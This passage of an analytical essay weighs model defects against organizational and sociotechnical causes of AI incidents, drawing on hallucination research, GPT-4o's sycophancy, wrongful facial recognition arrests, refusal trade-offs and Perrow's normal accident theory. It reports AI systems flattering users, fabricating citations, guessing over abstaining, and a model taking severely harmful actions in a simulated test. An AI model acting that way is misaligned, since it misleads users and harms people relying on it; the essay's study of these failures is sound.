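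This makes it risky to use one model to check another. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief, then ran the text through other AI tools to look for errors. The appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated.

Shared errors support premise 2 but weaken premise 1. The more often models fail in the same way, the less often replacing one with another would have prevented the harm. A supporter can avoid this problem by taking "a different model" to mean one that developers could have built, rather than one already on the market. But the premise is then harder to prove, because the supporter must show that such a model was feasible.

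The best objection to premise 2 is that unrelated deployers share more than their models. The lawyers on Charlotin's list also failed to look up the cases they cited, and a lawyer who caught the fabrications in time would not have appeared on it. Companies that build software on existing models may also have common weaknesses. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed another 86. The participants were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate when they prepared a project and selected a model. A failure that recurs across deployers could come from inadequate precautions as easily as from the models.

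Supporters can answer that lawyers were careless long before ChatGPT, but briefs full of nonexistent decisions were almost unheard of until lawyers had a tool that writes convincing citations to them. This seems to explain why the problem appeared when it did. But light checking had been tolerable only because printed law reports don't contain invented cases, and offices that adopted the new tool could have started checking more carefully. Recurrence is good evidence that the models contributed, but it can't show that they contributed more than the missing checks, because both were present in nearly every case on the list.

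### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models from different companies invent things. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

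Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is never worse. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

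They propose that each test announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from guessing becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it published the research. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right, and got 26 percent wrong. So a model that makes up far fewer answers was feasible, which is what the more generous reading of premise 1 requires. But the older model would rank higher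 on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

This work can support both the technical and the sociotechnical explanation. It describes a property of models that doesn't depend on who deploys them and that developers can reduce, which supports the technical explanation. But the property comes partly from a scoring convention that researchers and companies maintain together, and a developer that trains its models to abstain may rank lower as a result. Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical".

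### How far a repair reaches

When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, the repair reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT within about a day. Nobody outside OpenAI had to notice the problem, write a policy or train staff. Even a partial repair can prevent many incidents when many companies use the same model. Suppose a defect would cause one incident a year at each of 1,000 companies. A change to the model that removes 70 percent of these incidents would prevent 700 a year, while perfect safeguards at 50 of the companies would prevent 50.

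The example assumes that the developer knows how to make the change, but developers often don't know very well. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single root cause. Later models did better, which the company tentatively attributes to changes in their training environments. A 30 percent rate of severely harmful actions is still high, even in a simulated exercise designed to provoke them. A developer also cannot replace model weights that other people have already downloaded.

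A more basic objection is that the reach comes from the developer's central position and has little to do with the model. OpenAI first responded to the flattery with a new system prompt, which reached ChatGPT users at once without changing the model. Its central position had also let it deliver the faulty update to them within two days. Because a company in that position can fix or break a product for all its users overnight, the way it reviews changes matters a great deal.

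Supporters of the technical explanation can accept much of this. A system prompt works only as well as the model follows it, and OpenAI later withdrew the update even though the new prompt had already helped. Because mistakes spread so far, there is also reason to put more effort into getting the model right. These points support fixing the model when the defect is common and a repair is available. They don't apply to defects that no developer can yet remove, or to a weakness such as Amazon's misconfigured role, which no change to a model would have corrected.

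Even if all three premises are true, they show only that model defects cause many incidents, not most. Li and colleagues attributed most of the 499 generative AI incidents they studied to problems of use, and malicious use was prevalent among these. Because they coded the issues closest to the harm, a supporter of the model-defect explanation could still argue that a better model would have refused some of the malicious requests. But the supporter has to make that argument for each kind of misuse, and it is weak where the request looked innocent.

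### Where to stop asking why

The GPT-4o episode also raises a general problem with identifying causes, because each cause can be traced to an earlier one. GPT-4o flattered people because of how its reward signals were combined. OpenAI released that version because users seemed to like it and no launch test measured flattery. The company had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Deadlines, competitors and the absence of any law requiring a test for flattery may help explain why. A critic of the technical explanation might conclude that a model defect is only the visible result of an organizational defect.

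That argument would rule out organizational explanations as well as technical ones. If having an earlier cause prevented something from being the main cause, OpenAI's launch process would be ruled out by competition among AI companies, and competition by whatever produced it. Choosing the cause closest to the harm is no better, because when a flattered user acts on bad advice, the closest cause is often the user's own decision.

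Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990) that investigators tracing a chain of causes backward tend to stop at a familiar cause they know how to fix. An engineer who studies GPT-4o will therefore probably stop at the reward signals, and a manager at the launch review. This describes much of the disagreement about AI incidents, but it doesn't justify either stopping point, because the cause of an incident shouldn't depend on the investigator's profession.

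A better reason to stop at the model is that, once training ends, it responds in the same way whatever led the company to train it like that. If a reckless developer and an unlucky one released identical models, their users would get the same flattery. In causal analysis, the model is said to "screen off" its history, which means that someone who knows exactly how the model behaves learns nothing more about a given conversation by finding out why the company made it that way.

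This justification applies only to causes that act through the model, such as a badly chosen reward signal. An investigator who stops at the model will miss causes that act alongside it, such as a broad access role or a lawyer's failure to check a citation. The justification also holds only for the current model. The same company will build the next version, whose behavior will depend on the history that an investigator can ignore when explaining the current model's behavior.

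How far back to trace the cause therefore depends on which incidents the explanation is meant to cover. The updated model is a reasonable stopping point for the conversations of late April 2025. For the whole series of GPT-4o updates, it is the launch process, and for false statements by models from many developers, it may be the benchmarks. OpenAI fixed the model by restoring the older version, and it changed the launch process by committing to block future launches over behavior problems even when user tests look good. Restoring the older model ended the flattery within days, but only the commitment could affect models that OpenAI had not yet trained.

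## What is lost when analysis stops at the model

An investigator who stops at the model leaves out whatever people did with its output. Software engineers routinely leave things out through abstraction, which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. A programmer can use a ready-made routine to sort a list of customers alphabetically without knowing how it works, and the routine's author doesn't need to know about the customers. Nobody could build large software without abstraction, which also lets a developer test a model once and sell it for thousands of purposes.

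Stopping the analysis at the model causes trouble when the property that matters doesn't belong to the model. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal courts, rather than of the tools inside them. It describes five "traps", errors that come from leaving relevant social facts outside the boundary of analysis. The paper is a conceptual argument for researchers who design fair software, and its main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match are a good test of the idea, because court filings and news reports describe what police did after the match.

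### From a candidate list to an arrest

Police start with a probe image, often a frame from a security camera. Software converts the face into numbers, compares them with those of every face in a gallery, such as a database of mug shots, and gives each comparison a similarity score. In an automated use such as boarding a plane, the software reports a match only if the score reaches a threshold. In *Face Recognition*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) explains that in investigations the software often applies no threshold and returns the highest-scoring candidates, up to eight in his example, for a person to review.

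If the image shows one culprit, a list of eight different people contains at least seven innocent ones, and eight if the culprit isn't in the gallery. An innocent person on the list is therefore no sign of a malfunction. Nor can a detective use the scores to tell how likely a candidate is to be the culprit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that they are not probabilities.

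The detective should then look for independent evidence before asking a judge for a warrant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen. The true figure is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used facial recognition.

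In several of these cases, a simple check would have cleared the suspect. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault after a search using a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police had no corroborating evidence. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. She was accused of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been.

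Alain Vizcay Osorio's case shows how much can depend on one detective. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes his lawsuit over a 2024 arrest for check fraud in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which returned two different men, so at least one result had to be wrong. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, but alleges that Kilmer checked nothing further. Under department policy, a match is only a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank, according to *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026). Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

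The software also wrongly matches people from some groups more often than others. The Federation's report draws on NIST tests in which algorithms compared good photos of two different people. The best algorithm as of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Figures for narrow groups are noisy, and wrongly labeled photos can inflate them. One company's chief scientist told the Federation that the difference between racial groups is closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice.

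Algorithms differ widely in how much their false positive rates vary between groups. In NIST's December 2025 examples, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women, while with another algorithm no group's rate is more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. A police force can therefore reduce the disparity by buying different software, which supports the technical explanation. But these tests use much better photos than most security cameras produce, and nobody has comparable figures for surveillance images.

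### The five traps

Selbst and colleagues define the *framing trap* as a failure to "model the entire system" that has to meet a social criterion such as fairness. In these cases the criterion is that police should not arrest innocent people, and the system includes the detective and the judge. Someone who tests only the software can correctly report a low error rate without learning how many arrests are wrong. To avoid the trap, a police force would test the officers' decisions along with the software and measure how many arrests are wrong. Adding a human reviewer is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard images, so a reviewer may be unable to correct them.

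The *portability trap* is a failure to understand that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Face recognition that works for unlocking a phone, where the user faces the camera and can try again, may fail on images of a suspect, who does neither. Poor images can make the software miss people, and Grother shows that a tiny, blurred face can also get a high score against the wrong person. The right settings also depend on the use. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition at its default threshold of 80 percent, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots. Amazon replied that 80 percent suited tasks such as finding celebrities on social media and that it recommended 99 percent for police work. The remedy is to state a tool's intended uses and test it with the images and procedures people will use in practice.

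Equal error rates are not enough to determine whether a tool is fair. Assuming they are is an example of the *formalism trap*, a failure to account for the full meaning of social concepts such as fairness, which depend on procedure and context, are open to dispute, and cannot be settled by mathematics alone. Suppose an algorithm has a 1 percent false positive rate for each of two groups of equal size. If police run 8,000 searches for people from one group who aren't in the gallery and 2,000 for people from the other, they should expect 80 false matches in the first group and 20 in the second.

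The law on arrests is also largely about procedure. In November 2026 the judge in Osorio's case ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". On that reasoning, even a correct match would not justify an arrest by itself. The judge also saw good reason to think that the warrant would have been refused if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The ruling only lets the lawsuit continue, but it suggests that police should tell the judge how they found a suspect and that the defense should be able to challenge the method.

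The *ripple effect trap* is a failure to understand how a new technology changes the behavior and values of the social system that adopts it. British police use facial recognition to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photos. Tests at a lower setting found false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and greatly reduced it by raising the threshold for a match. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later.

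The algorithm was the same throughout, so a study of the model alone would miss this decision. Officers seem to have come to judge searches by how many leads they produced. Their complaint had some basis, because searches with a higher threshold also miss more real culprits, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. The government has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias.

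A match can also weaken the checks that follow it. In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video picked Williams out of a set of photos. The software had already selected Williams because he resembled the thief, so the contractor's choice added little independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to make arrests based only on a match, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies, which could reveal such effects before a tool is in general use.

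The *solutionism trap* is a failure to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. A call to Lipps's employer or bank might have done more for her than a more accurate algorithm would have after her wrongful arrest. Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build the tool at all. The answer isn't always no. The Federation reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in its first five years of use, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Without it, detectives would rely more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes.

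The traps help an investigator find missing causes, but they don't show how much each cause matters. Police in North Dakota would probably never have heard of Lipps without the false match, so by the but-for test the software was a cause of her arrest. An investigator who stops at the software can't explain why a lead resulted in six months in jail.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

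Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a broader argument about safety, mainly in connection with misuse. It has three premises:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model often cannot see that context.
3. A model that cannot see what makes an output harmful will either allow some harmful uses or refuse harmless ones.

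Therefore, developers cannot secure safety in the model alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email with a link to a malicious website. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no information about the website. The model could avoid helping fraudsters only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses should be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

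They acknowledge that the premise about context has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They added that many developers refuse all requests for nude images anyway, and that this is a reasonable trade-off.

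That concession suggests a more general test. Let *q* be the share of a certain kind of request that is malicious, *H* the harm that refusing one malicious request prevents, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing an innocent one. If the model can't tell the requests apart, refusing them all is worthwhile when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*.

If one email request in 100,000 is malicious, refusing them all is justified only if the harm from helping with a malicious request is more than 99,999 times the benefit of helping with an honest one. Detailed help with growing a dangerous virus could do enough harm to justify turning away many honest biologists, unless they and the attacker could easily find the same help elsewhere. So even a model that cannot see the context can sometimes be the right place for a safeguard.

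Some failures are bad in almost any context. An invented court decision is false no matter who reads it, and GPT-4o's flattery was unhelpful to nearly everyone. How much harm such outputs do still depends on whether people rely on them, but improving the outputs doesn't require information about the user's plans. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument and agree that studying models makes sense there. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to much of the evidence that model defects are a main cause of incidents.

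The premise that models lack context has weakened since 2024 because many now work as agents. An agent that builds a fake login page, writes the email and sends it has seen the whole fraud. The Claude models in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed had evidence that they were on the real internet but misjudged it. But an attacker can still divide a fraud among several models or lie about having permission. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company reviewing hundreds of requests from one account can detect misuse more easily than a model judging each request separately, which is a reason to put some safeguards in the AI system around the model.

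Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than the two titles suggest, since they never called work on models useless. They still disagree with Cullen about where most of the effort should go. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they maintained that the main defenses against misuse must lie outside the model.

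*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a later essay, takes a stronger position, using the example of a system that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system limits what its model can do, however intelligent the model is. The example is sound, but people buy general-purpose agents because they can do many things, and an engineer can't restrict them nearly as tightly without making them useless.

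Safety can't be secured in the model alone, so there is reason to look beyond it. It doesn't follow that the model matters less than its surroundings. Their relative importance depends on how much harm each safeguard would prevent.

### How far to widen the analysis

Critics can object that sociotechnical explanations have no natural boundary. Osorio's arrest involved a detective, the department that trained him, the judge who issued the warrant, the company that sold the software, and the history of policing that determined whose mug shots are in the gallery. An explanation that includes everything can't be wrong, but it gives nobody in particular a reason to act. Selbst and colleagues partly agree, since including every person and thing that interacts with a tool would remove the benefits of abstraction.

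Their own modest rule is that analysts should include at least one technical and one social element, and state which parts of the system they examined. This prevents the worst omissions, but an account of Osorio's case could satisfy it by covering the software and the detective while ignoring the police department. They also suggest identifying the decision to which a standard of fairness applies. For a wrongful arrest, that would extend the analysis at least as far as the warrant. Other researchers divide the task into layers, as Weidinger and colleagues do for safety tests, or follow the control structure, the hierarchy of people and organizations meant to keep a process safe.

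A more practical rule is to keep widening the analysis as long as the next factor could change the choice of repair. Florence already had a policy that a match is only a lead. If the detective ignored it, as the lawsuit alleges, writing another policy would do little, so an investigator should look at how the department trains and supervises its detectives. The history behind the gallery probably wouldn't change what the department does next month, but it could matter a great deal to a legislature deciding whose photos police may search. The right boundary depends partly on who will act on the analysis.

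The weakness of this rule is that an organization that commissions an investigation can define the available repairs so that none affects its leaders. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss planning theorist, argued in the 1980s that every boundary involves a value judgment, and that people who bear the consequences should be able to challenge it. They can do that only if they know what the analysts found. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that even the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias in the police database only in late 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did.

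## Normal accidents, or failure without a faulty part

Investigators who widen their analysis of an accident usually find somebody who should have acted differently, such as a detective who skipped a check. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), however, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents happen because several small, common failures combine in a way that nobody anticipated. An investigator who examines the parts and people in such an accident one by one finds nothing seriously wrong with any of them. If AI incidents are like this, neither a better model nor better management will reliably prevent them.

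### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Moisture from a blocked water filter interrupted the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but the valves in their pipes were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid a light that would have shown this. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then it stuck open. Another light made it appear closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

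Emergency pumps forced more water in, but the operators cut them back because their instruments suggested that one part of the cooling system was about to fill completely, which they had been trained to avoid. The core was actually running short of water, and more than half of it melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, there were four failures, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

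### Complexity and coupling

Perrow attributes such accidents to interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in unexpected ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, each step affects the next in a familiar order. In a tightly coupled system, unlike a loosely coupled one, a change in one part quickly affects others, and there is little slack in which to pause or find a substitute.

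| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

In a component failure accident, such as a disastrous dam failure, one part fails and others follow in a predictable sequence that engineers can understand. A system accident, or normal accident, results from several failures that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Perrow considers component failure accidents preventable and far more common than system accidents.

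Charles Perrow claims that in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some serious accidents are unavoidable, whatever care people take. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. They are unavoidable partly because the parts can combine in too many ways for anyone to test. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

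How much the claim matters depends on the period in question. If each system has a chance *p* of a system accident in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *N* system-years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If 100 plants run for 30 years, they accumulate 3,000 plant-years. If the chance of an accident in each plant-year is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one accident is about 95 percent. If it is one in a million, the chance of at least one is 0.3 percent. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports a similar objection from other safety researchers, who consider an accident's inevitability irrelevant in practice if it is likely to happen long after the system has been retired.

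Perrow doubts that good management can solve the problem. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, and an organization can hardly provide both. Extra safety devices can also increase the danger. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966 after a piece of metal, installed as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some dangerous systems, scale them back, or redesign them to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

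### Applications to AI

Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI applications have both properties and may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their algorithms are opaque, and those that work in networks or compete in markets can act faster than a person can intervene. Maas made an exception for uses in which people slow the process down, such as a court that has time to notice bias in a risk score before acting on the score.

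This argument infers too readily that an opaque model is a complex system. Perrow lists limited understanding as a sign of complexity, but his theory is about how parts interact. If a single model gives a wrong answer for reasons nobody can trace, the failure is unexplained, but it is still the failure of one component.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, thought that AI models were not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change, and it has, since agents now routinely call other models and act through outside software. They added two properties to Perrow's. AI is easily available, so failures can start in very many places, and its design is incomplete, because it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. Both make harm more likely, but neither turns a component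 failure into a system accident. They also wrote that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had described, although Perrow blamed it on large, avoidable mistakes.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's grid into a procedure for assessing a product before it fails. An analyst rates the coupling and complexity around the AI component, looks up the risk of a system accident, and separately estimates the greatest possible damage. For the movements of a robot vacuum cleaner, they estimated a medium risk and maximum damage of $200. A similar robot later got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics. The incident shows how hard it is to list a device's interactions with its surroundings in advance, though it was hardly a system accident.

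### A market crash, a chatbot and a cloud outage

The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, in which US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, was plausibly a system accident. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had begun selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

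In one 14-second period these programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, so the high volume didn't mean, as it usually does, that there were plenty of buyers. Each program could work as designed while the market as a whole failed. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading then stopped the fall in futures prices, which suggests that the tight coupling mattered. This isn't a perfect example of failure without a faulty part, because using an algorithm that ignores price was risky, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing deceptive orders that day.

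Air Canada's chatbot is a much simpler case. In November 2022 it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. One component gave one wrong answer, and anyone could understand the failure. There was also plenty of slack, since an employee admitted the error a year before the ruling and the airline could have paid then.

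A recent outage fits the theory better than most AI incidents do. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud services in Virginia failed for more than 14 hours, disrupting many websites and apps. According to Amazon, several copies of a program updated the internet addresses of a database service, so that the service could survive the loss of one copy. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was cleaning up outdated data, then deleted the old set and left the service with no address. Engineers restored the addresses within three hours, but a backlog then overwhelmed the system that manages Amazon's servers, and the engineers had no established procedure for that.

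The redundancy meant to protect the service helped bring it down, much as Perrow would expect. But the programs involved were ordinary automated programs, not AI models. The AISI test agents that used instructions left online by an earlier agent are a weaker example, because their interaction was not too fast for people to stop.

### How many AI incidents could qualify

Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires at least two failures that interact unexpectedly, in a system too tightly coupled for anyone to contain the damage. Voice-cloning scams, invented court citations and wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match rarely meet these conditions. Nobody appears to have counted how many recorded AI incidents do. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, but sorted them only by intent, finding some malice in eight.

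Many entries would not count as accidents in Perrow's sense. In a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* (2021), he says an accident must substantially damage a system and disrupt its output. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, could keep answering questions. System accidents therefore seem likely to make up a few percent of entries at most, although this is a judgment based on the usual kinds of incident, not a count. The records may also miss some system accidents, because journalists have no obvious AI system to name when an outage has many interacting causes. The share could rise as companies connect more agents to each other.

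### Vague terms and reliable organizations

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and offers little guidance for policy. The Amazon outage illustrates the problem with the theory's definitions. It looks like an unforeseen interaction between programs, but a critic could equally call it a programming fault that one more check would have prevented.

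Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that accident records don't match Perrow's grid. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash, whereas mining, which Perrow considers less complex, is dangerous. But Perrow's claim is about one kind of accident, not the total number, and mines may have many component failures. This defense makes the theory hard to test. As *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a record without accidents never rules out a future one, and analysts can often choose whether an accident qualifies by how they define the system. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems complex partly because they had accidents. He later cited a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory,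 so testing is at least possible.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) responds to the complaint that few accidents qualify as normal accidents by arguing that a small category of unavoidable accidents is still important. That is reasonable for nuclear power, where one accident can be a catastrophe, but it is less helpful for explaining most AI incidents.

High-reliability theory is another challenge to Perrow. Its researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, close attention to small problems and a willingness to let experienced front-line staff make decisions. The record would be evidence against Perrow if these systems were complex and tightly coupled.

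Dulac and colleagues argue that they are neither. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. The researchers wrote that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work, which no developer of a large AI model could say. The evidence therefore fits Perrow's theory, but it also shows that designers can sometimes loosen a system without giving up its benefits, which is why Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic. In AI, an equivalent might be a delay before an agent can delete anything, like the five-second trading pause in 2010.

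### When engineers' knowledge is wrong

Downer thinks Perrow's category of unavoidable accidents is too small. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. The engineers had divided the metal skin into small panels with straps designed to stop a tear from spreading. They believed tiny cracks around the rivets could not grow past the design's 40-inch limit between inspections. But cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack that the straps could not stop.

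In Perrow's terms this was a component failure, and so preventable. Downer calls it an epistemic accident, one that results from a well-founded but false engineering belief. Such accidents are more likely in highly innovative technology. Unlike normal accidents, they can recur in the same form until engineers correct the belief, and they teach engineers something new.

This idea supports part of the technical explanation, because the fuselage was faulty and a better one would have held, even though its makers had good reasons for their mistake. Some failures of AI models could be similar, because developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect behavior. But a failure is only of this kind if the developer had good reasons for its false belief. OpenAI could hardly claim this for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, given its testers' doubts. A developer also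 has less excuse for being surprised by a failure if it knows its tests are incomplete.

### Foreseen and ignored

Many researchers believe that most disasters were foreseeable. The British sociologist Barry Turner found in the 1970s that the disasters he studied followed unheeded warnings, and Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, likewise argue that organizations knew of the hazards beforehand. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot air defense system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Long continuous operation had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but nobody had given it priority.

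Cases in which someone could have acted on a warning support an organizational explanation and contradict a normal-accident explanation, in which nobody made a serious mistake. Both explanations are sociotechnical, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other, so it is wrong to combine that evidence as support for a single theory. Perrow accepts that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster were avoidable. He blames preventable accidents partly on pressure to produce and on investigators who find it convenient to blame operators.

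Even the Three Mile Island accident was preceded by warnings. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how, at an Ohio plant in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water, as later happened at Three Mile Island. The Ohio reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity, and the operators found the problem in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn other plants, but their memo was still moving between departments when the Three Mile Island accident happened. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) concludes that management failures explain the accident and that it was not a normal accident.

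Perrow replies that the memo stands out only in hindsight. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and operators would have had to recall the right warning and recognize that it applied. This is a good reason not to expect every warning to be heeded, but it is less convincing for this memo, which identified the same mistake the operators later made. Babcock & Wilcox sent the memo to every plant with the same equipment soon after the accident, so the company could clearly have sent it earlier, though doing so might not have prevented the accident.

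The same test applies to AI incidents. The AWS employee who called the Kiro outage "entirely foreseeable" was in effect denying that it was a normal accident.

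## Accidents as failures of control across an organization

An accident can happen without a faulty part, as Perrow argued, and can still be preventable. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control, which happen when the people and machines in charge of a system let it leave safe limits. She named her general theory of how accidents arise STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

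### Constraints, controllers and feedback

In STAMP, safety is a property of a whole system rather than of its parts. A system stays safe as long as its controllers enforce constraints, such as a limit on the pressure in a chemical reactor. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its internal picture of the current state of whatever it controls. It updates this model with feedback from instruments or reports. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident by taking an action that would have been appropriate if the model were right.

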